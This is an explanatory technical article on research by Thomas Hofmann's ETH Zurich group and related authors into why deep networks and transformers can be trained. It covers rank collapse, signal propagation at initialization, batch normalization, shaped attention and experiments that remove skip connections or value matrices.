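# Thomas Hofmann's group at ETH Zurich on why transformers and deep networks can be trained

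## The group and the problem of training deep networks

Thomas Hofmann is a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, where he leads the Data Analytics Lab. Much of the lab's recent work is about why the standard training procedure works on deep neural networks, the models behind current image and language systems, and which parts of their design the procedure depends on. According to ELLIS Alicante's profile page *Thomas Hoffmann*, which misspells his name, he received his doctorate from Bonn in 1997, held faculty posts at Brown University and in Darmstadt, and then spent about eight years at Google in Zurich before joining ETH in April 2014. ML Anthology's bibliography *Hofmann, Thomas* lists 118 publications, starting in 1993. Seven co-authors recur in the papers on training: Lorenzo Noci, Sotiris Anagnostidis, Antonio Orvieto, Sidak Pal Singh, Gregor Bachmann, Bobby He and Amir Joudaki.

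*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), one of the best-known papers from this circle, showed how a transformer can start out in a state that blocks part of its own training. Hofmann is not among its six authors (Noci, Anagnostidis, Luca Biggio, Orvieto, Singh and Aurelien Lucchi), though all six have published with him at other times. The title page lists the first five in ETH's computer science department (Biggio also at the company CSEM) and Lucchi at the University of Basel, but it lists no lab. Singh's page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists Hofmann as one of his two doctoral advisers. The others' shared papers and department make a tie to the lab likely, but don't establish who was a member in 2022.

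Hofmann has explained in general terms why he thinks such theory matters. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' interview *The Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems* (2020), he said that researchers can train gigantic models on huge amounts of data but "do not sufficiently understand how and why they work". For example, he said, models often predict from statistical correlations and miss causal relationships. He also said that universities cannot compete with large companies in applying such models, but can lay the foundations for better ones. He did not mention language models, and the interview came three years before his papers on training transformers.

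### Gradient descent and the transformer block

A neural network passes its input through $L$ layers. A basic layer multiplies a vector of $d$ numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $d$ is the width of the network, and $L$ is its depth.

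Training begins with initialization, the random setting of all the weights. Gradient descent then repeats one step many times. It measures the network's error (the loss) on some examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The stochastic version, SGD, uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

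Depth makes training harder. By the chain rule, the gradient for an early layer is a product with one factor for every later layer. If each factor shrinks the gradient by a tenth, a hundred layers leave about 0.00003 of it, and the early weights hardly move. This is the vanishing gradient problem. The usual remedy is to choose the variance of the random weights, about $1/d$ for linear layers and $2/d$ for ReLU layers, where $d$ is the layer width, so that vectors keep roughly the same length from layer to layer. This does not control the angles between them.

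A transformer works on a sequence of $T$ tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector of $d$ numbers, and these vectors form the rows of a $T \times d$ matrix $X$. The model is a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, and attention computes

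$$S = A\,X W^V, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(X W^Q)(X W^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Row $i$ of $A$ therefore holds the shares in which token $i$ draws on every token in the sequence, and row $i$ of $S$ is the matching weighted average of the values. Averages tend to resemble one another, so attention can make tokens more alike, and for that reason angles matter a good deal in transformers.

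The second part, called the feedforward part, applies the same small network to each token separately. Attention and the feedforward part each sit on a residual branch, which computes an update, while a skip connection carries the input forward unchanged. The block then adds the update to the input. Normalization layers rescale each token's vector to a standard size. The original transformer normalizes after the addition (Post-LN), while a later variant normalizes inside the residual branch (Pre-LN).

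### Why random layers make different inputs parallel

A representation is the vector that a layer outputs for a given input. Signal propagation is the study of how the lengths of these vectors, and the angles between them, change from layer to layer. Researchers mostly study the network straight after initialization, partly because random weights are easier to analyse than trained ones, and partly because gradient descent starts from whatever the random network computes.

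The simplest case is a stack of $L$ linear layers with no activation function. The network then multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, the product $B = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1$ of $L$ random matrices. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which here gives

$$Bx = \sigma_1 (v_1 \cdot x)\, u_1 + \sigma_2 (v_2 \cdot x)\, u_2 + \dots$$

The $v_i$ and the $u_i$ are two sets of perpendicular directions, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how much $B$ stretches each $v_i$. In a product of independent Gaussian matrices, the ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ shrinks exponentially with $L$. After enough layers, the first term is much larger than the others, and every output lies almost on the line through $u_1$, whatever the input. Changing the variance cannot prevent this, because it multiplies all the singular values by the same number.

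In rank collapse, a network's hidden vectors for different inputs all end up close to one line, so their rank, the number of independent directions among them, falls in effect to one. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Hadi Daneshmand, Jonas Kohler, Francis Bach, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2020) explains how this affects training. The gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights of one output neuron is the example's last hidden vector times a number. If all the hidden vectors lie on one line, so do all these gradients, and a picture of a shoe and a picture of a coat move the weights along the same line. The paper calls this directional gradient vanishing, because the steps may be of a decent size but their direction has nothing to do with the input.

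They also proved that skip connections alone do not solve the problem. In their residual network, each layer multiplies by $I + \gamma W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $W$ is the layer's random weight matrix, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the residual branch. With Gaussian weights and a fixed $\gamma$, the product of the layers, rescaled to a standard size, still converges to a rank-one matrix as depth grows. For uniformly distributed weights, they proved this convergence only along some sequence of growing depths. Shrinking $\gamma$ in proportion to $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, avoids the problem but makes every layer of a deep network nearly the identity.

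### Batch normalization and rank

Batch normalization offers another way out. For each neuron, it divides the activations by their root mean square over the current batch of $N$ examples. The usual version first subtracts the mean, which the proof leaves out; on an image network called VGG the omission made no difference to performance. If the columns of the $d \times N$ matrix $H_\ell$ are the representations of the batch at layer $\ell$, the network that Daneshmand and colleagues analysed is

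$$H_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{BN}\!\left(H_\ell + \gamma W_\ell H_\ell\right)$$

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on a "soft" rank, the number of singular values of $H_\ell$ with $\sigma^2/N$ at least some threshold $\tau$. Averaged over infinitely many layers, the soft rank is at least $(1-\tau)^2\sqrt{(1-\alpha)\,d}$, where $d$ is the width and $\alpha$ is a constant below one. It therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of the width, however deep the network.

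The proof tracks the correlations between neurons. Let $M = HH^\top/N$. After batch normalization, its diagonal entries are all 1, and entry $(i,j)$ is the correlation of neurons $i$ and $j$ over the batch. The rank of $H$ is at least $r = d^2/\|M\|_F^2$, where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. In a collapsed network, every entry is $+1$ or $-1$, so the sum is $d^2$ and $r$ equals 1. If the neurons are uncorrelated, the sum is only $d$ and $r$ equals $d$. The proof models the layers as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Under a distribution that one further layer leaves unchanged, the expected change in $\|M\|_F^2$ is zero. A Taylor expansion for small $\gamma$ gives a formula for this change, and setting it to zero gives an upper bound of $d^{3/2}/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ on the expected value of $\|M\|_F^2$, which implies the lower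 bound on the rank.

The theorem assumes that the network is linear and that the input batch already has full rank. The weights must be independent, symmetric around zero and bounded, which strictly excludes Gaussian weights. The factor $\gamma$ must be small enough, though it need not shrink with depth. The authors also assume, without proof, that the Markov chain has a single invariant distribution. They prove that $\alpha$ is then below one, but growth like $\sqrt{d}$ also requires that $\alpha$ not approach one as the network gets wider. Their evidence for this comes from simulations, in which $\alpha$ stayed below 0.9 for widths above 10 and fell as the width grew.

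The guaranteed values are small. With $\alpha$ at 0.9 and a width of 256, the bound on $r$ is about 5, and the bound on the number of singular values above the threshold $\tau = 1/2$ is about 1.3. The theorem establishes that the rank does not decay with depth, but the simulations are better evidence of its size in practice. They ran through a million layers at widths from 8 to 256, and the rank grew like $\sqrt{d}$ for a much wider range of $\gamma$ than the proof covers, even without skip connections.

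The training experiments test whether any of this matters for learning. In the first, the authors trained ReLU networks of width 128 and depths from 1 to 32 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Without normalization, the rank of the last hidden layer collapsed with depth, and networks of more than 10 layers learned essentially nothing in 75 passes through the data. With batch normalization, the rank stayed high and accuracy fell only slightly by depth 32. This result alone is weak evidence that rank affects learning, because the signal in the networks without normalization was also shrinking at every layer. Their default initialization draws weights with variance $1/(3d)$, a sixth of what a ReLU layer needs to preserve lengths.

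The interventions are more convincing. Because $r$ is differentiable, the authors could raise it directly by adjusting each layer's weights with a few steps of gradient ascent before training. Scaling all representations together does not change $r$, so the procedure targets their directions rather than their lengths. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training of plain networks prepared this way slowed down much less with depth, and the deep ones trained faster than their batch-normalized counterparts. Such networks can therefore be trained without batch normalization, provided that something else keeps the rank up.

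The authors also tried the reverse, lowering the rank of networks that had batch normalization by drawing the weights uniformly from $[0, 2/\sqrt{d}]$ instead of $[-1/\sqrt{d}, 1/\sqrt{d}]$. The variance is the same, but no weight is negative, so all the neurons in a layer compute fairly similar sums. The rank dropped, and VGG and ResNet, two much larger image networks, could no longer fit CIFAR-10. This counts against explanations in which batch normalization helps regardless of the starting weights, for instance by smoothing the loss. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because a nonzero mean also changes other properties of the weight matrices. In a last experiment, SGD largely preserved the rank that a network started with, and 32-layer networks given more of the preparatory steps learned faster.

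All of these are image networks. The theorem does not apply to transformers, because they mostly use layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector separately rather than each neuron's values across a batch.

### What the activation function decides

Daneshmand and colleagues proved their theorem for linear networks and left ReLU to experiment. Joudaki and Hofmann (2024), in *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks*, took up the nonlinear case with a different method. They follow two inputs through a random network with activation function $\phi$, scaled so that lengths stay constant, and track the cosine $\rho_\ell$ between the two representations at layer $\ell$. As the width goes to infinity the random fluctuations average out, and each layer changes the cosine by a fixed rule:

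$$\rho_{\ell+1} = \kappa(\rho_\ell), \qquad \kappa(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(X)\phi(Y)\right]$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$. For ReLU, two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

The useful step is to expand $\phi$ in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. If the coefficients are $c_k$, the cross terms cancel and

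$$\kappa(\rho) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} c_k^2\, \rho^k$$

No coefficient in this series is negative, so the curve of $\kappa$ rises and bends upwards between 0 and 1. The scaling of $\phi$ makes it end at $\kappa(1) = 1$. It can therefore meet the diagonal $\kappa(\rho) = \rho$ at most once before that end point. The cosine settles at this meeting point if there is one, and otherwise climbs to 1. Joudaki and Hofmann proved that for any nonlinear activation function, every pair of inputs that starts with a cosine strictly between −1 and 1 converges to the same value, which is never negative. Much of the earlier work had established this only for pairs already close to the limit, which excludes pairs such as a photograph of a dog and one of a cat.

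Which limit applies depends on $\kappa(0)$ and on the slope $\kappa'(1)$.

| Activation function | $\kappa(0)$ | $\kappa'(1)$ | Limit of the cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tanh | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |
| ELU | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| GELU | 0.19 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| ReLU | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| sigmoid | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 |

The ReLU slope here is exactly 1, rather than the 0.95 that Joudaki and Hofmann printed. The slope is the average of $\phi'(X)^2$, and the derivative of the scaled ReLU is $\sqrt{2}$ for half of all inputs and 0 for the other half. By their theorem, ReLU representations therefore become parallel at a polynomial rate, not the exponential rate they report. For inputs that start at right angles, the bound for this case puts the cosine within about 0.05 of 1 after 100 layers.

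Skip connections slow the approach to the limits but do not change them, which agrees with the linear result of 2020. (In this model the skip path has its own random matrix, whereas a real one passes the input on unchanged.) Layer normalization after the activation function changes the limit. It replaces $\kappa(\rho)$ with $(\kappa(\rho) - \kappa(0))/(1 - \kappa(0))$, which is zero at $\rho = 0$, so a ReLU network makes all inputs perpendicular instead of parallel. A simpler normalization that divides by the root mean square, without subtracting the mean, changes nothing in this limit.

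High rank at initialization is not enough by itself. Perpendicular representations have the highest possible rank, so they are ideal by the standard of the 2020 paper, but in the limit every pair of inputs becomes perpendicular. Two nearly identical photographs of a shoe end up at the same angle as a shoe and a coat, and the network has lost the information about which inputs were alike. Joudaki and Hofmann conclude that a designer has to balance depth against the nonlinearity of the activation function, so that some of the original similarity survives to the last layer.

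Their method takes the width to infinity before considering depth, and the order matters. For a linear network $\kappa(\rho) = \rho$, so the angles never change at infinite width. At any finite width, however, the same network collapses to rank one with depth, as the product of random matrices showed. Real networks have finite width and depth, and Joudaki and Hofmann leave the difference between finite and infinite width to future work.

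## Proofs about transformers before training

Attention in a transformer can cause rank collapse among the tokens of a single input sequence. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) worked out how fast this happens when nothing counteracts it.

### Attention without skip connections

They analysed a stack of attention layers with no skip connections and no feedforward parts. Write the token matrix as $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + D$, where every row of the first term is the same vector $x$ and $D$ holds the differences between tokens. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. After the terms that cancel for this reason, the rows of the attention matrix $A$ differ from one another only through a term quadratic in $D$. Attention then multiplies $D$ by this matrix, so the differences that survive the layer are cubic in the old ones.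 If $\delta_\ell$ is the size of $D$ at layer $\ell$,

$$\delta_{\ell+1} \le b\,\delta_\ell^3, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \sqrt{b}\,\delta_L \le \left(\sqrt{b}\,\delta_0\right)^{3^L}$$

The constant $b$ grows with the weights and the number of attention heads (copies of attention that run in parallel in one layer). The exponent is exponential in the depth $L$, so the rate is doubly exponential. Repeated averaging with fixed weights would give only an exponential rate.

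If $\sqrt{b}\,\delta_0$ is 0.9, the bound is about 0.06 after three layers and 0.0002 after four. If it is 1.1, the bound grows rapidly with depth and guarantees nothing, so the theorem covers only small weights or tokens that start fairly close together. In experiments, Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three well-known language models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet), and tokens from Wikipedia biographies quickly became identical, both before and after training. In theory, feedforward parts slow the collapse if they can strongly stretch the differences between tokens. Layer normalization does not prevent the collapse, because it only multiplies the token matrix by other matrices, which never raises the token matrix's rank.

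With skip connections, the output is a sum over paths of every length, including one that skips all the layers and passes the input through unchanged. In small trained models with six layers, paths through a single attention layer kept much of the accuracy, while long paths did little better than guessing. But the formal claim about skip connections is weak, because it is only that some weights exist that preserve the differences, and the example sets all the value weights to zero. Noci and colleagues studied random weights in 2022.

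### What collapse does to queries and keys

The query weights affect the output $S = AXW^V$ only through $A$. A small change in them therefore changes the output by

$$dS = (dA)\,X W^V$$

Each row of $A$ sums to one before and after the change, so each row of $dA$ sums to zero. If every token equals $x$, then $(dA)\mathbf{1}x^\top = 0$, so shifting attention from one token to another has no effect, and the gradients for the queries and keys are exactly zero. The value weights still receive a gradient because the average token is not zero. The argument requires tokens to have the same length as well as the same direction, since parallel tokens of different lengths still give the queries a gradient.

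For tokens that are similar but not identical, Noci and colleagues averaged the squared gradient over random weights. Averages involving a softmax are hard to compute, so they assumed uniform attention, in which every entry of $A$ is $1/T$. Their justification is that the scores at initialization shrink to zero as $d_k$ grows with $d$ fixed. They also took the tokens to be Gaussian, with variance $\sigma^2$ per entry and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, and treated the size of the tokens as independent of their alignment. With $d_k = d$ this gives

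$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W^Q}\right\|^2 = \sigma^6\,\frac{T-1}{T}\,(1-\rho)^2\, d\,(T+d), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W^V}\right\|^2 = \sigma^2 d^2\left(1+(T-1)\rho\right)$$

As tokens align, the gradient for the queries shrinks and the gradient for the values grows.

### Why skip connections alone are not enough

Restoring the skip connection, with a factor $\alpha$ on the attention branch, makes each layer compute $X + \alpha S$. Under uniform attention, every row of $S$ is the average token times $W^V$, so attention adds the same random vector to every token. The differences between tokens do not change, while their shared component keeps growing.

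Let $N$ be the sum of the squared lengths of the $T$ tokens, and let $M = T\|\bar{x}\|^2$ be the part of $N$ due to the average token $\bar{x}$. The value weights preserve squared length on average, and the cross terms average to zero because each layer's weights are independent of those in earlier layers. In expectation, one layer therefore multiplies $M$ by $1+\alpha^2$ and leaves $N - M$ unchanged. The feedforward parts, which Noci and colleagues had to treat as linear, multiply $M$ and $N$ by the same factor, so they do not affect the correlation.

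Suppose that the tokens start with equal lengths and correlation $\rho_0$. The average token's share of $N$ is then $c = (1+(T-1)\rho_0)/T$ at the start. With $a = (1+\alpha^2)^L$, its share after $L$ layers and the resulting correlation are

$$R = \frac{ac}{1+(a-1)c}, \qquad \rho = \frac{TR-1}{T-1}$$

which simplifies to

$$1-\rho = \frac{1-\rho_0}{1+(a-1)c}$$

For a sequence of 64 orthogonal tokens, $\rho_0 = 0$ and $c = 1/64$:

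| Residual factor | Layers | $\rho$ | $(1-\rho)^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 12 | 0.985 | 0.00024 |
| $\alpha^2 = 1/12$ | 12 | 0.025 | 0.95 |

With an ordinary skip connection, twelve layers reduce the expected squared gradient for the queries by a factor of about 4,000 if the tokens keep a fixed length, as they do under Post-LN. As the part shared by all tokens grows, the normalization scales each token back to standard size, which also shrinks the differences between tokens.

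Any fixed $\alpha$ has the same result, because $a$ grows exponentially with depth. If $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$, however, $a$ never exceeds $e \approx 2.72$, and $\rho$ in this example stays below 0.027 at any depth. In simulations, Pre-LN slowed the alignment even without this scaling, probably because the skip path grows from layer to layer while each update keeps a standard size, so later updates change it proportionally less.

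### A translation test and the question of Adam

Most people train transformers with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Plain SGD usually does much worse. Noci and colleagues suggested that the imbalance between query and value gradients is part of the reason, since Adam enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are small.

They tested the idea on IWSLT14, a German-to-English translation benchmark, with six encoder and six decoder blocks. For their own SGD variants, they removed all normalization layers and initialized the residual factors at $1/\sqrt{L}$. In one variant they also multiplied the attention scores by 8.5. They chose this value from the two gradient formulas so that query and value gradients would match in size. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

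| Training method | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| SGD, Post-LN | 31.36 |
| SGD, residual scaling | 32.79 |
| SGD, residual scaling and softmax temperature | 35.69 |
| Adam, Post-LN | 35.39 |

The temperature improved results twice as much as the residual scaling did, as one would expect if the imbalance matters. But this doesn't isolate the effect of the imbalance, because larger scores also make attention more selective from the start, which could help for other reasons. SGD ran for 250,000 updates and Adam for 100,000, so the result shows that SGD can reach Adam's quality on this task, but not that it does so as quickly.

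Orvieto later returned to the question with Robert Gower in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), training over 1,300 language models to compare Adam with simpler rules. One of these, signed momentum, keeps only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient, so all weights move by the same amount however small their gradients are. This removes any imbalance between queries and values. Signed momentum beat SGD but stayed behind Adam even after careful tuning. The imbalance may therefore explain part of Adam's advantage over SGD, but it can't explain all of it. They also found that Adam performs nearly as well when its two averaging rates are equal, and in that case its steps follow from running estimates of each gradient's mean and variance.

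### Shaped attention

Residual scaling weakens every attention layer. Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, a paper with Hofmann among its seven authors, changed the attention matrix itself and kept the strength of the branches fixed as depth grows. Each layer computes $\lambda X + \gamma A X W^V$, with $\lambda^2 + \gamma^2 = 1$ and

$$A = I + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Y}{\tau}\right) - \frac{1}{T}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad \tau = \tau_0\sqrt{d\,d_k}$$

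where $Y$ holds the products of queries and keys and $\tau_0$ is a constant.

Expanding the softmax for a large temperature $\tau$ gives a leading term of $1/T$, the uniform average. Changing the temperature cannot shrink this term, which pulls the tokens together by a fixed amount in every layer, so the formula subtracts it. The remainder is close to zero and would pass on almost nothing, so the formula adds the identity matrix, which makes each token pass on mainly its own value. With the usual temperature, $\sqrt{d_k}$, the effect of attention would still build up over many layers. The additional factor $\sqrt{d}$ reduces the effect on the tokens' inner products to about $1/d$ per layer. In simulations with width 300 and depth 150, leaving out any of these changes made the inner products or the correlations degenerate.

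The step size of $1/d$ is what makes the theory work. Let $V = XX^\top/d$ be the $T \times T$ matrix of inner products between tokens. Each layer changes it by a small trend plus a small random kick:

$$V_{\ell+1} \approx V_\ell + \frac{f(V_\ell)}{d} + \frac{G(V_\ell)\,\xi_\ell}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\xi_\ell$ is random noise that comes from the layer's weights. If $L$ and $d$ go to infinity together with $L/d$ fixed, the steps merge into a stochastic differential equation,

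$$dV_t = f(V_t)\,dt + G(V_t)\,dB_t$$

in which $B_t$ is Brownian motion and the "time" $t$ runs from 0 to $L/d$. The solution is a probability distribution over the inner products at the last layer, across random draws of the weights. This is more than the earlier calculations provide. Joudaki and Hofmann's infinite-width rule has no randomness left in it, and the $\rho$ of the 2022 paper is a ratio of averages, which can look healthy while individual networks collapse. For a shaped network of width 200 and depth 150, the simulated equation matched the actual distribution of correlations closely.

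The trend $f$ is cubic in $V$, so it can drive a large $V$ to infinity in finite time. Noci and colleagues therefore proved convergence only up to the moment when $V$ passes a chosen bound. They did not prove that $V$ stays bounded at every ratio of depth to width. To make $V$ blow up, they needed tokens about ten times the normal length and a large $\gamma$, and lowering $\gamma$ delayed the blow-up. Instability therefore seems unlikely with ordinary inputs, but the theorem does not rule it out. In preliminary language-modelling runs, the shaped transformer trained without layer normalization about as fast as well-tuned standard models. In later experiments, researchers built simplified transformer blocks around shaped attention.

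### How well the assumptions hold

Uniform attention is the most questionable assumption in the 2022 paper. By the paper's formula, when $d_k = d$ the score between two tokens has variance $\|x_i\|^2\|x_j\|^2/d^2$. For token vectors of length 1, this variance is tiny and attention is nearly uniform. But layer normalization gives token vectors a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, which raises the variance to about 1, enough for the weights within a row to differ several-fold. The paper's simulations also depart from the theory for inputs of this size.

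Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object that a uniform attention matrix already has rank one, so assuming uniform attention presupposes much of the collapse it should explain. They instead studied random, unequal attention weights as the sequence gets longer. If the input tokens are orthonormal, which requires $T \le d$, the largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix is 1, while the others shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$. After a single layer, the stable rank of $XX^\top$ (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them) tends to 1, meaning that one direction dominates the matrix. The stable rank also fell as the context grew in untrained models of the BERT family.

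Nait Saada and colleagues overstate this for one layer when they describe it as all tokens converging to a single point. In their model, the cosine between two output tokens is about $1/(1+s^2)$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the attention weights relative to their squared mean. If the scores have variance 1, the cosine is 0.37, even for a very long sequence. The remaining differences are spread over so many directions that they barely affect the stable rank, and a second layer without skip connections averages them away. Their analysis therefore largely supports the uniform approximation for deep stacks and long contexts. They propose subtracting $1/T$ from every attention weight, as shaped attention does, though they reached this from the eigenvalues. The subtraction stops the collapse with context length but only slows the collapse with depth. They also say the 2022 paper showed that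 value gradients vanish, but its result concerns queries and keys.

A group mostly at Samsung Research dropped several of the other simplifications. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, derived formulas that include ReLU, correlated inputs and dropout, which sets a random fraction $p$ of activations to zero during training. Because dropout hits each token differently, the output of an attention block has a correlation of $1-p$ instead of 1. For a feedforward block with input correlation $\rho$, the output correlation is roughly

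$$(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{\rho}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\right)\rho^2\right)$$

With $p = 0.1$, this lowers any correlation above about 0.65, and the correlation settles at a value below 1. Kedia and colleagues attribute this to both dropout and ReLU, but their formula supports only dropout as the cause. At $p = 0$ the feedforward block raises every correlation below 1, as Joudaki and Hofmann's result for ReLU would predict. A stable value below 1 also doesn't guarantee useful gradients, because the factor $(1-\rho)^2$ is only 0.04 at $\rho = 0.8$.

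Their estimate for real inputs matters more for the worked example, because it puts the correlation between input tokens slightly above 2/9 rather than at zero. With $\rho_0 = 2/9$, 64 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, the 2022 formula gives a correlation of 0.95 after only six layers. With $\alpha^2 = 1/12$, the correlation is 0.44 after twelve layers. Residual scaling still prevents collapse, but it preserves less of the original difference between tokens than the orthogonal case suggests. Assuming uniform attention also leaves out the effect of the query and key weights. When Kedia and colleagues doubled these weights at initialization, gradients grew 10,000-fold through a 192-layer model.

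### From initialization to training

All these theorems describe transformers at the start of training. In *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (August 2026), Liu and Herty prove results about training itself, for an idealized model with infinitely many tokens and attention heads and a continuous depth. In this model, training changes a probability distribution over heads, and the same distribution is used at every depth.

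They prove that training a single attention layer converges exponentially fast to the global optimum from any reasonable start. The proof assumes that the layer reads from a fixed distribution of tokens, which makes the prediction linear in the distribution over heads, and that the loss is convex in the prediction. It also assumes weight decay, random noise in the updates and a technical condition called a log-Sobolev inequality, which holds if the weight decay is strong enough. Because of the noise, training converges to the optimum of a slightly modified loss, which approaches the original as the noise goes to zero.

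Composing layers destroys the convexity, and Liu and Herty prove only local convergence for deep transformers. They assume a squared loss on the average output token, no noise, and an initial loss close to the minimum. They also assume that the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly small changes in the weights move the output, has no eigenvalue near zero at initialization and changes smoothly. Under these assumptions, the weights stay near their starting point throughout training. They describe global convergence for deep transformers as an open problem. The kernel condition also does not rule out rank collapse. The value weights alone can satisfy it, so it could hold in a network whose queries and keys receive no gradient.

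## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the transformer

If skip connections and normalization layers only kept tokens from becoming parallel, another way of doing that could replace them. Researchers can test this by removing parts of the transformer and comparing how fast the loss falls.

### Training without skip connections

He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, were the first to train deep transformers with neither skip connections nor normalization layers. Bobby He was then at Oxford, and Hofmann was not an author. If one leaves out the feedforward parts and starts the value weights as orthogonal matrices, only the attention matrices affect the inner products between tokens. Let $\Sigma_\ell$ be the $T \times T$ matrix of these inner products after layer $\ell$. Then

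$$\Sigma_\ell = \Pi_\ell\, \Sigma_0\, \Pi_\ell^\top, \qquad \Pi_\ell = A_\ell A_{\ell-1} \cdots A_1$$

They chose $\Sigma_\ell$ for each depth and then derived attention matrices that produce it. If $A_\ell = B_\ell B_{\ell-1}^{-1}$, neighbouring factors cancel in the product of attention matrices. With orthonormal input tokens and $B_0 = I$, this leaves $\Sigma_\ell = B_\ell B_\ell^\top$. In their best version, the cosine between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $e^{-\gamma_\ell |i-j|}$. By the last layer $\gamma_\ell$ falls to 0.005, so tokens 100 positions apart have a cosine of only 0.61. To give softmax attention these matrices at initialization, they set the query weights to zero, added fixed numbers to the attention scores and rescaled the rows.

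On a collection of Wikipedia articles, an ordinary 36-block transformer without skip connections got stuck at a loss of about 7.5, even with normalization layers. The modified one reached 2.79 without normalization layers. But on C4, a larger collection of web text, a 32-block version needed about five times as many steps as a Pre-LN transformer to reach the same loss. When He and colleagues put weighted skip connections back but still left out normalization, the model matched the Pre-LN transformer, and both had a perplexity of 24.7 after 50,000 steps (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better).

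Preventing rank collapse is therefore enough to make a deep transformer trainable, but skip connections also make training faster, and the theory of random weights does not explain why.

### Simplifying the block one part at a time

Bobby He later joined ETH, where he and Hofmann tried to recover the lost training speed in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023). Their baseline was a Pre-LN model with 18 blocks of width 768, trained to predict the next token in Python files from GitHub. They used about 700 million tokens in the main runs and tuned the learning rate for each design.

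The group began by removing the skip connection around attention. Shaped attention, which adds an identity matrix, prevented collapse, and they initially scaled the feedforward branch by 0.1. As in the earlier work, the model trained, but more slowly than the baseline.

The cause seems to lie in the value matrices $W^V$ and the projection matrices $W^P$, which mix the outputs of the attention heads. With identity attention, and setting the feedforward parts aside, an $L$-layer model without skip connections multiplies its tokens by one long product:

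$$f(X) = X\, W_1^V W_1^P\, W_2^V W_2^P \cdots W_L^V W_L^P$$

Every training step changes all the factors, and the changes compound. If each of the 36 matrices in an 18-block model stretched one shared direction by 5%, the product would stretch it almost sixfold. In a Pre-LN network, the skip connections make each branch's contribution relatively small, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate of the weights in the branch. He and Hofmann imitated this by writing each matrix as

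$$W = W_{\text{init}} + \beta\, \Delta W$$

with $W_{\text{init}}$ fixed, $\beta$ a small constant, and only $\Delta W$ trained, starting from zero. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\Delta W$ is $\beta$ times the gradient for $W$. The resulting change in $\Delta W$ is multiplied by $\beta$ again when it enters $W$, so a step of plain gradient descent becomes

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \beta^2\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

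Adam divides out one of the two factors of $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the matrices move about a tenth as fast. Small values of $\beta$ recovered most of the lost training speed. Lowering the learning rate of these matrices directly also helped, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from smaller updates.

Starting from the identity matrix worked better than starting from a random orthogonal matrix, although the two are equivalent in the theory. With the identity, He and Hofmann could set $\beta$ to zero, so that the matrices never changed, and still match the baseline after the same number of training steps. They therefore removed all the value and projection matrices except the first layer's value matrix, since keeping that one helped very slightly. Each of the 12 heads now passes on a fixed 64 of the 768 numbers in a token's vector, and the model has 146 million parameters instead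 of 167 million. When they let the model learn how far to move from the identity, almost every layer stayed close to it, and the final loss was slightly worse (1.194 against 1.178).

Value matrices may still be useful in ordinary transformers. When He and Hofmann restored the attention skip connection, fixing these matrices to the identity slightly hurt performance, and they have no satisfying explanation for the difference. The simplified block also arguably still has a skip connection. When the value and projection matrices are the identity, shaped attention outputs a multiple of its normalized input plus a mixture of the other tokens. That multiple did not shrink to zero in training, so the input still has a direct path through the attention layer.

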